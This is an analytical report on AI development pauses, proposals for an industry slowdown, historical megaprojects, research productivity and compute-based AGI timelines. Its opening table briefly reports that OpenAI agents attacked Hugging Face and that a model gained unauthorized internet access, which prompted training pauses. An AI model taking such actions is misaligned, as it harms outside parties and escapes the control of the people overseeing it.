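In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work, which is a partial test of whether competition fully determines the pace of AI development. If it did, no developer would slow down unless its rivals did too.

In February, Anthropic rewrote the policy in which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is roughly what the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts, since a company can take more precautions when it is further ahead.

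| Period | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February – June 2026 | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | Safety |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning of its latest models, for two weeks | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model had gained unauthorized internet access |
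| November 2026 – January 2027 or later | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation | To improve security and alignment first |

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, so they don't show that it would slow down without one. The two cases at Anthropic are better tests. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons. He thinks this probably lost it much of a lead of several months. But Anthropic could use the model for research in the meantime, so the delay may have had little effect on progress toward AGI.

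The training delay affects progress more directly. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next models at least six weeks late. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart.

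The six-week delay is slightly shorter than the median time a model leads Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could plausibly make up the loss with one good release. The delay is also only partial, because smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, but has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

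Outsiders also have to take the company's word for the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points this out but accepts that some date probably did move, because the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing had disclosed a delay of more than a month. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay was harmless.

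If one company pauses while capable rivals continue, AGI is delayed by less than the length of the pause. In the first race formula, if one of five equal companies stops for six weeks, the expected date moves back by a fifth of that, or about eight days. It would move back the full six weeks if all five stopped, or if only the company that stopped had a real chance of reaching AGI. Rivals could also speed up to take advantage of a pause, though there is no clear sign yet that they have.

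### Slowing down together

Amodei's main proposal is therefore a slowdown for every frontier developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he opposes a complete halt but wants developers to improve models more slowly while safety work catches up. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger.

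Altman quickly agreed, and Elon Musk expressed support. In November, on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. The plan accepts that "competition drives progress" but proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. It also calls for common standards, so that careful companies don't lose to careless ones. UA.News points out that the plan doesn't specify what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

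Other executives disagree. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. If companies can hold back dangerous models on their own, there is less need for a collective slowdown. But that decision concerned one release, and Meta did not promise to keep waiting if its rivals moved ahead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also rejected a slowdown, which would reduce orders for his company's chips.

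President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. A few days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which does not limit how fast companies develop AI. His opposition matters because companies may need the government's help to slow down together. An agreement among competitors to develop products more slowly could count as illegal collusion, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

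The race models show why such agreements are legally suspect. If each company spends more than is worthwhile for the group, all of them can gain by agreeing to spend less, whether or not the public benefits. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, similarly argues that investors would see a clearer route to profit if developers stopped putting billions into an endless race. The companies' self-interest doesn't make the safety arguments wrong, but it is a reason to have someone outside the industry set the limits.

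Amodei now asks Congress to do this by law. One of his proposals is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. At 14 points a year, a delay of 60 to 90 days would leave researchers with AI tools 2.3 to 3.5 points weaker. If each point adds about 9 percent to research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the proposed rule would reduce that effort by 18 to 26 percent, and Anthropic's version would reduce it by less than 5 percent. The true effects are probably smaller, because the 9 percent estimate is likely too high and both rules allow some safety work.

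Congress has not passed such a law. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) expects pressure for new restrictions to grow as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

American rules would not bind Chinese developers. If American companies slowed to half their present speed and Chinese companies did not slow down, an average lead of seven months would last 14 months. At half speed, it takes two years to gain an extra year, so the United States would lose its lead before gaining the time Amodei wants. He therefore also supports talks with China and strict controls on chip exports. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too.

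## What large spending has achieved on other hard problems

People who expect investment to bring AGI sooner often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon. In both cases a government set a hard goal, spent heavily and reached it within a decade. Other projects with large budgets have run for half a century or missed their goals, so money alone can't explain the successes.

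### Ten large projects

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the two projects with American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion, Apollo cost $98 billion and the energy research cost $118 billion. The table gives higher figures because prices have risen by roughly half since 2008. Its figures for cancer research, fusion and self-driving cars are the roughest, because no single organization paid for all the work.

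| Project | Goal | Cost in 2026 dollars | Duration | Result | Understood at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb | $33 billion | 1942–1946 | Successful test in July 1945 | Nuclear fission, and the theory of chain reactions |
| Apollo | A return trip to the Moon for astronauts | $150 billion | 1960–1973 | First landing in July 1969 | Rocketry and orbital mechanics |
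| Human Genome Project | The full sequence of human DNA | $6 billion | 1990–2003 | About 92 percent of the sequence, two years early | A sequencing method from 1977 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Covid-19 vaccines | $23 billion by the end of 2020 | 2020–2021 | First two vaccines authorized in December 2020 | The protein to target, and most of the techniques |
| US "war on cancer" | Cures for cancer | Over $300 billion (National Cancer Institute only) | Since 1971 | Death rate about a third below its 1991 peak | Little about how genes cause cancer |
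| US energy research | Clean, affordable and reliable energy | $180 billion | 1974–2008 | Mixed | Many energy sources, but not how to make new ones competitive |
| Fusion power | Electricity from nuclear fusion | Tens of billions from the US government alone | Since the 1950s | No power plant yet | The nuclear reactions, but not how to control the hot fuel |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | Computers that reason and converse | $1 billion | 1982–1992 | Working machines that few people used | Formal logic |
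| US Strategic Computing Initiative | Machine intelligence for military use | $3 billion | 1983–1993 | Useful components, but no general intelligence | Programs that applied expert rules in narrow fields |
| Self-driving cars | Cars that need no human driver | Over $100 billion | Since 2009 | Robotaxis in some cities | Sensors and maps, with prototypes that had finished test courses |

Companies now spend much more on AI than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. At their 2026 rate of about $2 billion a day, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend the full cost of the Manhattan Project in 17 days and of Apollo in 75. Each project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, while the four companies' capital expenditure is more than 2 percent. Their data centers also serve customers, so research budgets are a fairer comparison. The Manhattan Project cost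 about $7 billion a year in today's money and Apollo about $11 billion. OpenAI alone projected $9 billion for experiments and training compute in 2025.

### What the successful projects started with

Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and within months they knew that a chain reaction might power a bomb. President Roosevelt tentatively approved a project to build one in January 1942. On December 2, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, and Roosevelt gave final approval later that month. Most of the money therefore came after an experiment had confirmed the basic principle.

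The largest remaining problem was how to produce enough fuel. Because nobody knew which method would work best, the project built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium. This helped in 1944, when scientists found that plutonium would not work in the simple bomb design they had planned for it. They developed a more difficult design for plutonium while work on the uranium bomb continued. Even with the physics largely settled, the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about 15 times the planners' first estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944.

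Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, argue that people who want to copy the wartime research effort should study more than the atomic bomb. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which started the fission work before the Army took it over, also paid for research on radar, rockets, penicillin, malaria and dozens of other problems. It spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. Its director, Vannevar Bush, later called for more government support of basic research, partly because OSRD had depended heavily on what scientists already knew.

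Wartime spending on penicillin quickly scaled up a process that already worked, but it did not produce a synthetic alternative in time. Alexander Fleming had discovered the drug in 1928, and Oxford scientists had shown by 1941 that it could treat infections. American companies then learned to grow the mold in large tanks, and by 1944 they were making enough for the Allied armies. At the same time, hundreds of chemists in the United States and Britain tried to make penicillin without the mold. That project also had money, talent and urgency, but it found no practical method before the war ended, and the first full chemical synthesis came in 1957.

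Apollo needed a lot of new engineering but no new physics. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. NASA and its contractors had to build a much larger rocket, a lunar lander and a small guidance computer, and learn how to join two spacecraft in orbit. They could test most of these separately. Funding peaked in 1966, three years before the landing.

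The Human Genome Project also began with a working method, though a slow and expensive one. In May 1998, when the public project had finished only a small part of the sequence, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the genome in three years. That autumn the public project moved its target for finishing from 2005 to 2003, and it later moved up its deadline for a rough draft. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000.

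This is one of the clearest cases of a rival speeding up a research project, but competition was not the only cause. Both teams bought a new generation of sequencing machines around the same time, and Celera used the public project's data. Competition also had a drawback, because Celera restricted the use of genes that the public project had not yet sequenced for up to two years. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that these genes later received 20 to 30 percent less research and product development than comparable genes that had been public from the start.

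Operation Warp Speed saved time mainly by paying for steps to happen in parallel. A company normally waits for trial results before it builds a factory, because most vaccine candidates fail. In 2020 the American government paid for factories and doses in advance, so companies could start production during the trials. The first authorization came 11 months after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

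Not all of that time saving was due to the program. Pfizer took no federal money for development, although it had an advance order worth $1.95 billion. Researchers had also spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing messenger RNA vaccines. Gross and Sampat consider the program successful but narrow, and think a broader effort like OSRD's might have helped with the pandemic's many other problems.

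In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and foundations have since spent well over $10 billion on the search, and no vaccine exists. Almost nobody's immune system clears HIV, so researchers have no natural defense to imitate. Most people recover from Covid-19, so scientists working on that vaccine knew the immune system could defeat the virus and had to find a safe way to prepare it.

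### Why other projects took longer

In December 1969, supporters of the American cancer program bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon he could cure cancer. It quoted the cancer specialist Sidney Farber, who believed that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing. Congress passed the National Cancer Act two years later.

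Farber was wrong about how much scientists knew. They discovered only in 1976 that normal cells contain genes that can turn cancerous, and later learned that cancer is many diseases with different causes. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and doctors find some cancers earlier. The share of patients who survive at least five years rose from about half in the mid-1970s to about 70 percent. This is a large benefit, but it took decades longer than the program's supporters expected.

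Fusion is harder to classify, because governments never paid for the fastest plan. In 1976 American officials projected a demonstration power plant by 1990 with the highest level of funding and by 2005 with a much lower one. At the lowest level they considered, a plant might never be built. Actual funding soon fell below that. The lack of a plant therefore doesn't show that more money would have failed to produce one, though the projections may also have been too optimistic about the physics.

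Some fusion research has gone slowly despite large spending. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, has cost more than €20 billion. Its first plasma was originally due in 2016, and research is now scheduled to start in 2034. In December 2022, an American laser facility delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy to a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules out, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

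Energy research in general had money but no single goal. The Congressional Research Service identifies at least three aims that sometimes conflicted: a variety of energy sources, commercial success and environmental protection. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so it could accept almost any price. New energy technologies had to compete with oil, which became much cheaper in the 1980s. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created to support projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986.

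Two projects of the 1980s most resembled the present effort to build AGI. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason, translate and hold conversations. Its researchers used logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. They built machines with hundreds of processors, but ordinary computers improved so fast that few customers wanted specialized ones.

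The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, or roughly $3 billion in today's money. The goals were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning naval battles. The vehicle could follow a road slowly under good conditions, and some of the technology proved useful later, but DARPA gave up on general machine intelligence.

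Both supporters and critics of today's spending can cite these cases. The two projects together cost as much as four hyperscalers now spend in two days, and computers were far weaker, so perhaps the budgets were too small. But most of the money went to systems of handwritten rules, and a larger budget would probably have paid for more rules. A better method was available on a small scale in the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a van that DARPA had helped to pay for.

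Self-driving cars arrived much later and in fewer places than companies had promised. Google started its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to the technology within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By early 2026 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several American cities, but nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can.

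By one widely quoted estimate, the self-driving car industry had spent $100 billion by 2022, and much of it went to companies that later gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after it had spent more than $10 billion and one of the cars had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's owner could pay for more than a decade of losses, which mattered a great deal to its success, but rivals with billions of dollars still failed.

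### Which explanations fit, and where AI stands

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to identify in advance which problems research can solve. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* says they mainly compared vaccines with methods for teaching children to read. A vaccine works reliably because it contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, while the best way to teach reading depends on the child, the teacher and the school. *Three rules for technological fixes*, a blog post named after their article, lists their conditions: the technology must contain most of the cause-and-effect link between problem and solution, people must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and research must improve a standardized technical core that already exists.

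**A known principle** fits the cases less well than a technical core that already works, as in Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule. The four clear successes all started with a known principle, and cancer research did not. Fusion is the main counterexample, because physicists understood the reactions long before they could control the hot gas in which they occur. Fermi had a working chain reaction in 1942, but nobody in the 1950s had a small fusion reactor to enlarge.

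Observers disagree most about whether AI already has a working core. Altman and others who trust scaling think language models are that core, while LeCun thinks they are the wrong one. The human brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible, but engineers can't get a design from that fact alone, just as they couldn't get one for an airplane from the existence of birds. Physicists in 1941 could calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb would need. AI developers can't use scaling laws to calculate how much compute AGI needs, because those laws only predict a model's error.

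The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had measurable goals, since anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had come home. AGI has at least eight definitions, so success seems harder to recognize, as it was for the energy program. Companies can avoid this problem by aiming for measurable steps, such as a model that completes a month-long programming task.

Fusion shows the risk of relying on such steps. Over several decades, researchers made a roughly 10,000-fold improvement in the main measure of fusion performance, which combines the density, temperature and confinement time of the hot gas, but they still have no power plant. A field can make steady progress on a good measure and still be much further from its goal than it seems.

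**Fast feedback.** Sequencing machines gave results within hours, while cancer researchers may wait years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life. Speed helps only if the test measures the right thing. Developers of self-driving cars could test software in simulation every day, but the question that mattered most was how often their cars would kill someone. Researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that, at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no more dangerous than human drivers:

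miles needed = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

AI systems get fast, accurate feedback mainly in mathematics and programming. People who expect AGI soon think that skills learned there will transfer to other work, or that developers will find ways to grade that work. Sceptics expect progress elsewhere to slow, as it did for self-driving cars when they encountered rare situations.

**Work that can be divided.** The public genome project split the sequence among 20 centers in six countries, and Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak. But cancer research can also be divided among thousands of teams, so this condition doesn't distinguish the successes from the slower cases. It mainly affects how much faster a project goes once it has a working method. Large parts of AI research are easy to divide, although Trammell's argument about experiments that have to wait for earlier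 ones applies to any project.

AI companies must also please private buyers, whereas Apollo and the Manhattan Project had the government as their customer. The Congressional Research Service's reasoning implies that this should make success harder, as it did in energy. But AI companies can fund further work by selling partial successes, such as a model that only writes code, while a half-finished Moon rocket or fusion reactor earns nothing.

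These comparisons are easier to make with hindsight. Farber knew more about cancer than almost anyone, yet he mistakenly thought it was the same kind of problem as Apollo. Experts who now feel sure that AI has, or lacks, a working core could be making a similar mistake.

### How research gets more expensive

Case studies can't show what usually happens when research budgets grow. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for a general pattern in industries, products and companies. They define research productivity as

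research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That rate stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining it in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7 percent a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

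Moore's law is another example of what money can achieve. Chipmakers kept hiring, and chips kept improving at the same rate for more than four decades. Each doubling of transistors required only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before (18^(2/43) = 1.14). AI seems to need a larger increase for each doubling. If algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, each doubling of efficiency has taken twice the inputs of the one before. The comparison is rough, because AI companies may have expanded faster than they needed to. But if it is approximately right, a developer that stopped expanding would slow down much sooner than a chipmaker.

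Economists still dispute the general conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all American companies over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Companies whose patents grew faster also became more productive, and this link stayed fairly steady. The part of growth that patents did not account for declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

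Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because companies can split the same progress into more patents. The dispute also matters less for AGI than for economic growth. If companies find good ideas but struggle to profit from them, they would earn less, but that would not by itself prevent a new capability. The result for chips is a technical measurement that doesn't depend on how much the economy grew.

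Drug research has had the steepest decline in productivity. According to the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 and have since roughly doubled, but spending grew far more over the whole period.

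This happened while the tools of drug research improved enormously. DNA sequencing, for example, became cheaper even faster than computing. The OECD essay puts much of the blame on the tests researchers use to choose drugs before trying them on patients. Animal tests for bacterial infections predicted well which drugs would work in people, but tests for Alzheimer's disease and many advanced cancers are poor predictors. A company with a bad test can examine a hundred times as many compounds and still choose the wrong ones. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials, chosen with laboratory models that almost everyone involved considered inadequate.

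Past success also raises the cost of developing new drugs. Effective drugs become cheap when their patents expire, and a new drug for the same disease has to beat them. Companies therefore turn to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat. AI developers face a similar pressure from free models, though a better general model can replace an older one for almost every use.

Drug research may have stopped becoming less efficient, but its efficiency has not recovered much. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies, puts the cost of a novel drug at over $3.5 billion and finds that the industry still has problems despite recent stabilization. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* reports that development costs rose by another half a billion dollars per drug. Deloitte expects 9 percent of the drugs in late development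 to bring in about 70 percent of sales.

AI research could follow either example. Chips kept improving because manufacturers could measure the result they wanted, while drug research became less efficient partly because companies could not. Cheaper experiments should keep producing better models if benchmarks predict well whether a model can do real work. Otherwise, developers could run far more experiments but improve benchmark scores more than they progress toward AGI.

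### What happens when extra money arrives by chance

Extra funding can speed up research even if research gets more expensive. Funders choose fields that look promising, so comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones is a bad way to measure this effect. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using a quirk in the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research.

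Committees of specialists in a scientific method rank grant applications, and institutes devoted to particular diseases fund them. Suppose that experts on cell signaling rank two applications equally, just inside their top 12 percent. One goes to the cancer institute, which has so many better-ranked applications that its money runs out at the top 10 percent. The other goes to the heart institute, which has enough money to fund the top 15 percent. The heart project gets a grant, and the equally ranked cancer project does not.

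Azoulay and colleagues used this kind of luck to compare research areas of similar quality that received different amounts of funding. They looked for company patents that cited the resulting papers. They also looked for patents on related subjects that did not, to check whether public money had simply replaced private research. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 additional patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address.

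This is good evidence that money causes discoveries, even after allowing for crowding out. But it measures the effect of small additions to existing fields, and a patent is a much smaller achievement than a cure. Multiplying 2.3 patents by a thousand wouldn't reliably predict the effect of $10 billion, because a field may not have a thousand times as many good projects or researchers.

The effect on individual scientists can be much smaller. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. They reported in 2011 that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Many who missed a grant probably found other money or joined colleagues who had funding. The studies are compatible because a scientist who finds another source may take money that someone else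 would have used, while a larger budget for the whole field lets more people work. This suggests that an investor who turns down one AI startup may change little, but a fall in funding for the whole industry could matter much more.

The size and timing of a grant matter too. In 2017 Sabrina Howell published a similar comparison of small companies that had applied for grants from the US Department of Energy. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, while later grants of about $1 million had little effect. The early grant often paid for a prototype, which resolved investors' main uncertainty. If the same is true in AI, a modest sum for testing a neglected method could achieve more per dollar than a large addition to an established laboratory's budget.

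During World War II, the budget of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million two years later, for reasons largely unrelated to the commercial prospects of any field or region. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced the inventions OSRD funded and compared places and technologies that received more of the money with those that received less. The places that received more became centers of invention, with more high-technology companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

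The study can't account for every difference between these places. Ten states received about 90 percent of OSRD's money, and its largest contracts went to universities such as MIT and Caltech, which already had exceptional scientists. Some of a region's gains may also have come from people and companies moving there from elsewhere, which would weaken a claim about national progress more than one about the region.

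Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research in an industry led companies to raise their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent, so the public money did not discourage private research. They studied changes in military research budgets, which depend largely on politics and war. Their result is about public money, but it is evidence against the idea that the supply of researchers is so fixed that new spending only raises salaries.

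### Why famous projects mislead

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because they worked. Suppose that governments and companies start 100 very large research projects and 20 succeed. If people remember 90 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures, they will remember 18 successes and 16 failures. Judging from memory, they would put the success rate at 53 percent instead of 20 percent. All ten projects in the table are well known, so their success rate does not show how often large projects succeed in general.

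Records of companies have the same bias. The OECD essay compares drug research to a lottery, in which companies become well known after a win and then tend to return to average results. A study that starts with today's leading AI developers would leave out most of the companies that spent money and disappeared.

Comparing funded problems with unfunded ones can also overstate the effect of money if funders choose problems that were already more likely to be solved. Suppose one kind of problem has a 60 percent chance of being solved within ten years without extra money, another kind has a 10 percent chance, and a large budget would add 10 percentage points to either. If investors fund only the first kind, 70 percent of those problems will be solved, compared with 10 percent of the others. An observer who attributes the whole 60-point difference to money will overestimate its effect sixfold.

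Money for AI has also followed results. Large investment in neural networks came after AlexNet's success in 2012, and spending on language models grew much faster after ChatGPT. Spending and progress in AI are therefore closely related partly because progress attracts money. Money that follows results can still be needed for further progress, as it was for the atomic bomb, which required $2.2 billion even though Roosevelt had waited for evidence before funding it.

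Spending can also look less effective than it is when it goes to harder problems. Governments spend heavily on cancer because it kills many people, even though it is hard to cure, and drug companies move to difficult diseases after they have treated the easier ones. If AI developers finish the tasks that are easy to check and move on to harder ones, progress per dollar may fall even if the money is spent as well as it could be.

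To tell whether extra resources improve AI research or simply go to teams that would have done well anyway, researchers could look for money or computing power that arrived by chance, much as Azoulay and colleagues did in medicine. Late chip deliveries might create such chance differences. If a supplier's construction problems leave one research team without its new chips for six months while a similar team gets them on time, comparing their results would show what the chips contributed. Developers have the records to make such a comparison but have not published one.

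## How many years investment saves, and what a fall in funding would cost

Forecasters use models to estimate how much sooner AGI arrives because of investment, since they can't observe how the past decade would have gone with less money. In the most direct attempt, published in November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues link growth in compute to growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

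### From compute to time horizons

They start from the assumption that a model's time horizon *Y* depends on its effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the gain from algorithms *A*:

Y = F(A × C)

*F* can be almost any smooth function. If *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent, then

growth rate of *Y* = ε × (growth rate of *C* + growth rate of *A*)

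According to the equation for research progress, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ/β* times that of research compute. If training compute and research compute both grow at the rate *g*, the result is

growth rate of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute also grew at a steady rate. Both facts fit the equation only if *ε* stayed constant. If it remains constant and the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon will double about every 14 months instead. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.

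Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at about 0.45, so effective compute must grow 4.6-fold to double the horizon. With compute growing fourfold and algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, that takes about seven months. This matches METR's trend, but the match is not independent support because they calculated the 3.5-fold figure from that trend.

To check whether *ε* is constant, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, model families that each come in several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

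On logarithmic scales, the 30 data points lay close to straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95 percent after correcting for how much text each model had seen relative to its size. But the evidence comes from only two families, and the horizon leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Neither family consists of reasoning models, so the test does not show whether compute for reinforcement learning has the same effect.

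### The forecast and what it leaves out

Whitfill and colleagues then combined this rule with OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50 percent success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

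The delay is longer for the 80 percent standard because models reach it later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth drops to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was two years away takes six years, a delay of four. One that was three and a half years away takes ten and a half, a delay of seven.

If the leveling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, a slowdown causes a longer delay, because each further step takes more compute than the last. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

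The model treats compute as the only input to research on algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up research enough for progress to accelerate without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast would not apply if that happened. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result less. If companies keep hiring, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

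The model also leaves out inference compute, although a company can pay for an AI system to use more compute on each answer. And it assumes that new compute improves AI systems immediately, when developers need months to run experiments and train them.

The dates of 2029 and 2033 are outdated because the horizon now doubles every four months instead of every seven, and because OpenAI's spending plans have since grown. The rule that connects compute to horizons could still be right.

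### An updated illustration

By September 2026, the best models could complete tasks that take people more than 16 hours, with a 50 percent success rate. Reaching tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, would require that length to double 3.4 times. At four months per doubling, this would take 13.5 months, until late 2027. If the growth of compute halved, each doubling would take eight months and the total would be 27 months.

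The result for other levels of spending depends on whether algorithms slow down along with compute. The table uses 80,000 Hours' figures for training compute, in which spending grew 2.5-fold a year and better chips contributed another 1.7-fold. It assumes each change in spending lasts for the whole period.

| Yearly change in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Months to a 167-hour horizon if algorithms slow with compute | Months if algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year |
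|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold growth | 4.2-fold | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.2-fold growth | 2.1-fold | 27 | 18 |
| No growth | 1.7-fold | 37 | 21 |
| 25 percent fall | 1.3-fold | 82 | 24 |

If spending keeps growing at its present rate, AGI would arrive about two years sooner than with flat spending if algorithmic progress depends on compute, and about seven months sooner if it doesn't. A lasting fall in spending would cause a long delay in the first case but a delay of less than a year in the second.

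Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because no frontier developer has had to work for long with a fixed amount of research compute.

The starting point is also uncertain, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the true horizon is already 32 hours, the wait for month-long tasks is four months shorter at the present rate. The horizon at 80 percent success is about three hours, and it would have to double 5.8 times to reach a month. That would take 23 months at the present rate and 46 months at half that rate. 80,000 Hours extrapolates the same trend and also expects AI to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent success in 2028. Such a system would not necessarily be AGI, since METR's tasks cover only technical work.

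### How other forecasts treat money

Older timeline models usually treat spending as an assumption. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. She assumed the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would double roughly every two years until it reached about 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Her median date was around 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, such models give dates around 2030 when updated with newer data on compute and algorithms.

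In a model with a fixed compute target, a larger budget saves less time when algorithms improve faster on their own. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, a budget ten times as large buys today what the original budget would not buy for almost nine years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year without extra money, the same increase saves only 1.7 years.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds feedback from AI progress, as AI systems take over part of AI research and investors spend more once they see how useful AI has become. Sarma and colleagues point out that its results depend mostly on how quickly and how far AI can replace researchers, which nobody knows. GATE, the Epoch AI economic model in which investors should immediately invest $25 trillion, derives spending from the profits that automation would bring. It therefore describes what investors should do if its assumptions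 are right, which can be very different from what they will do.

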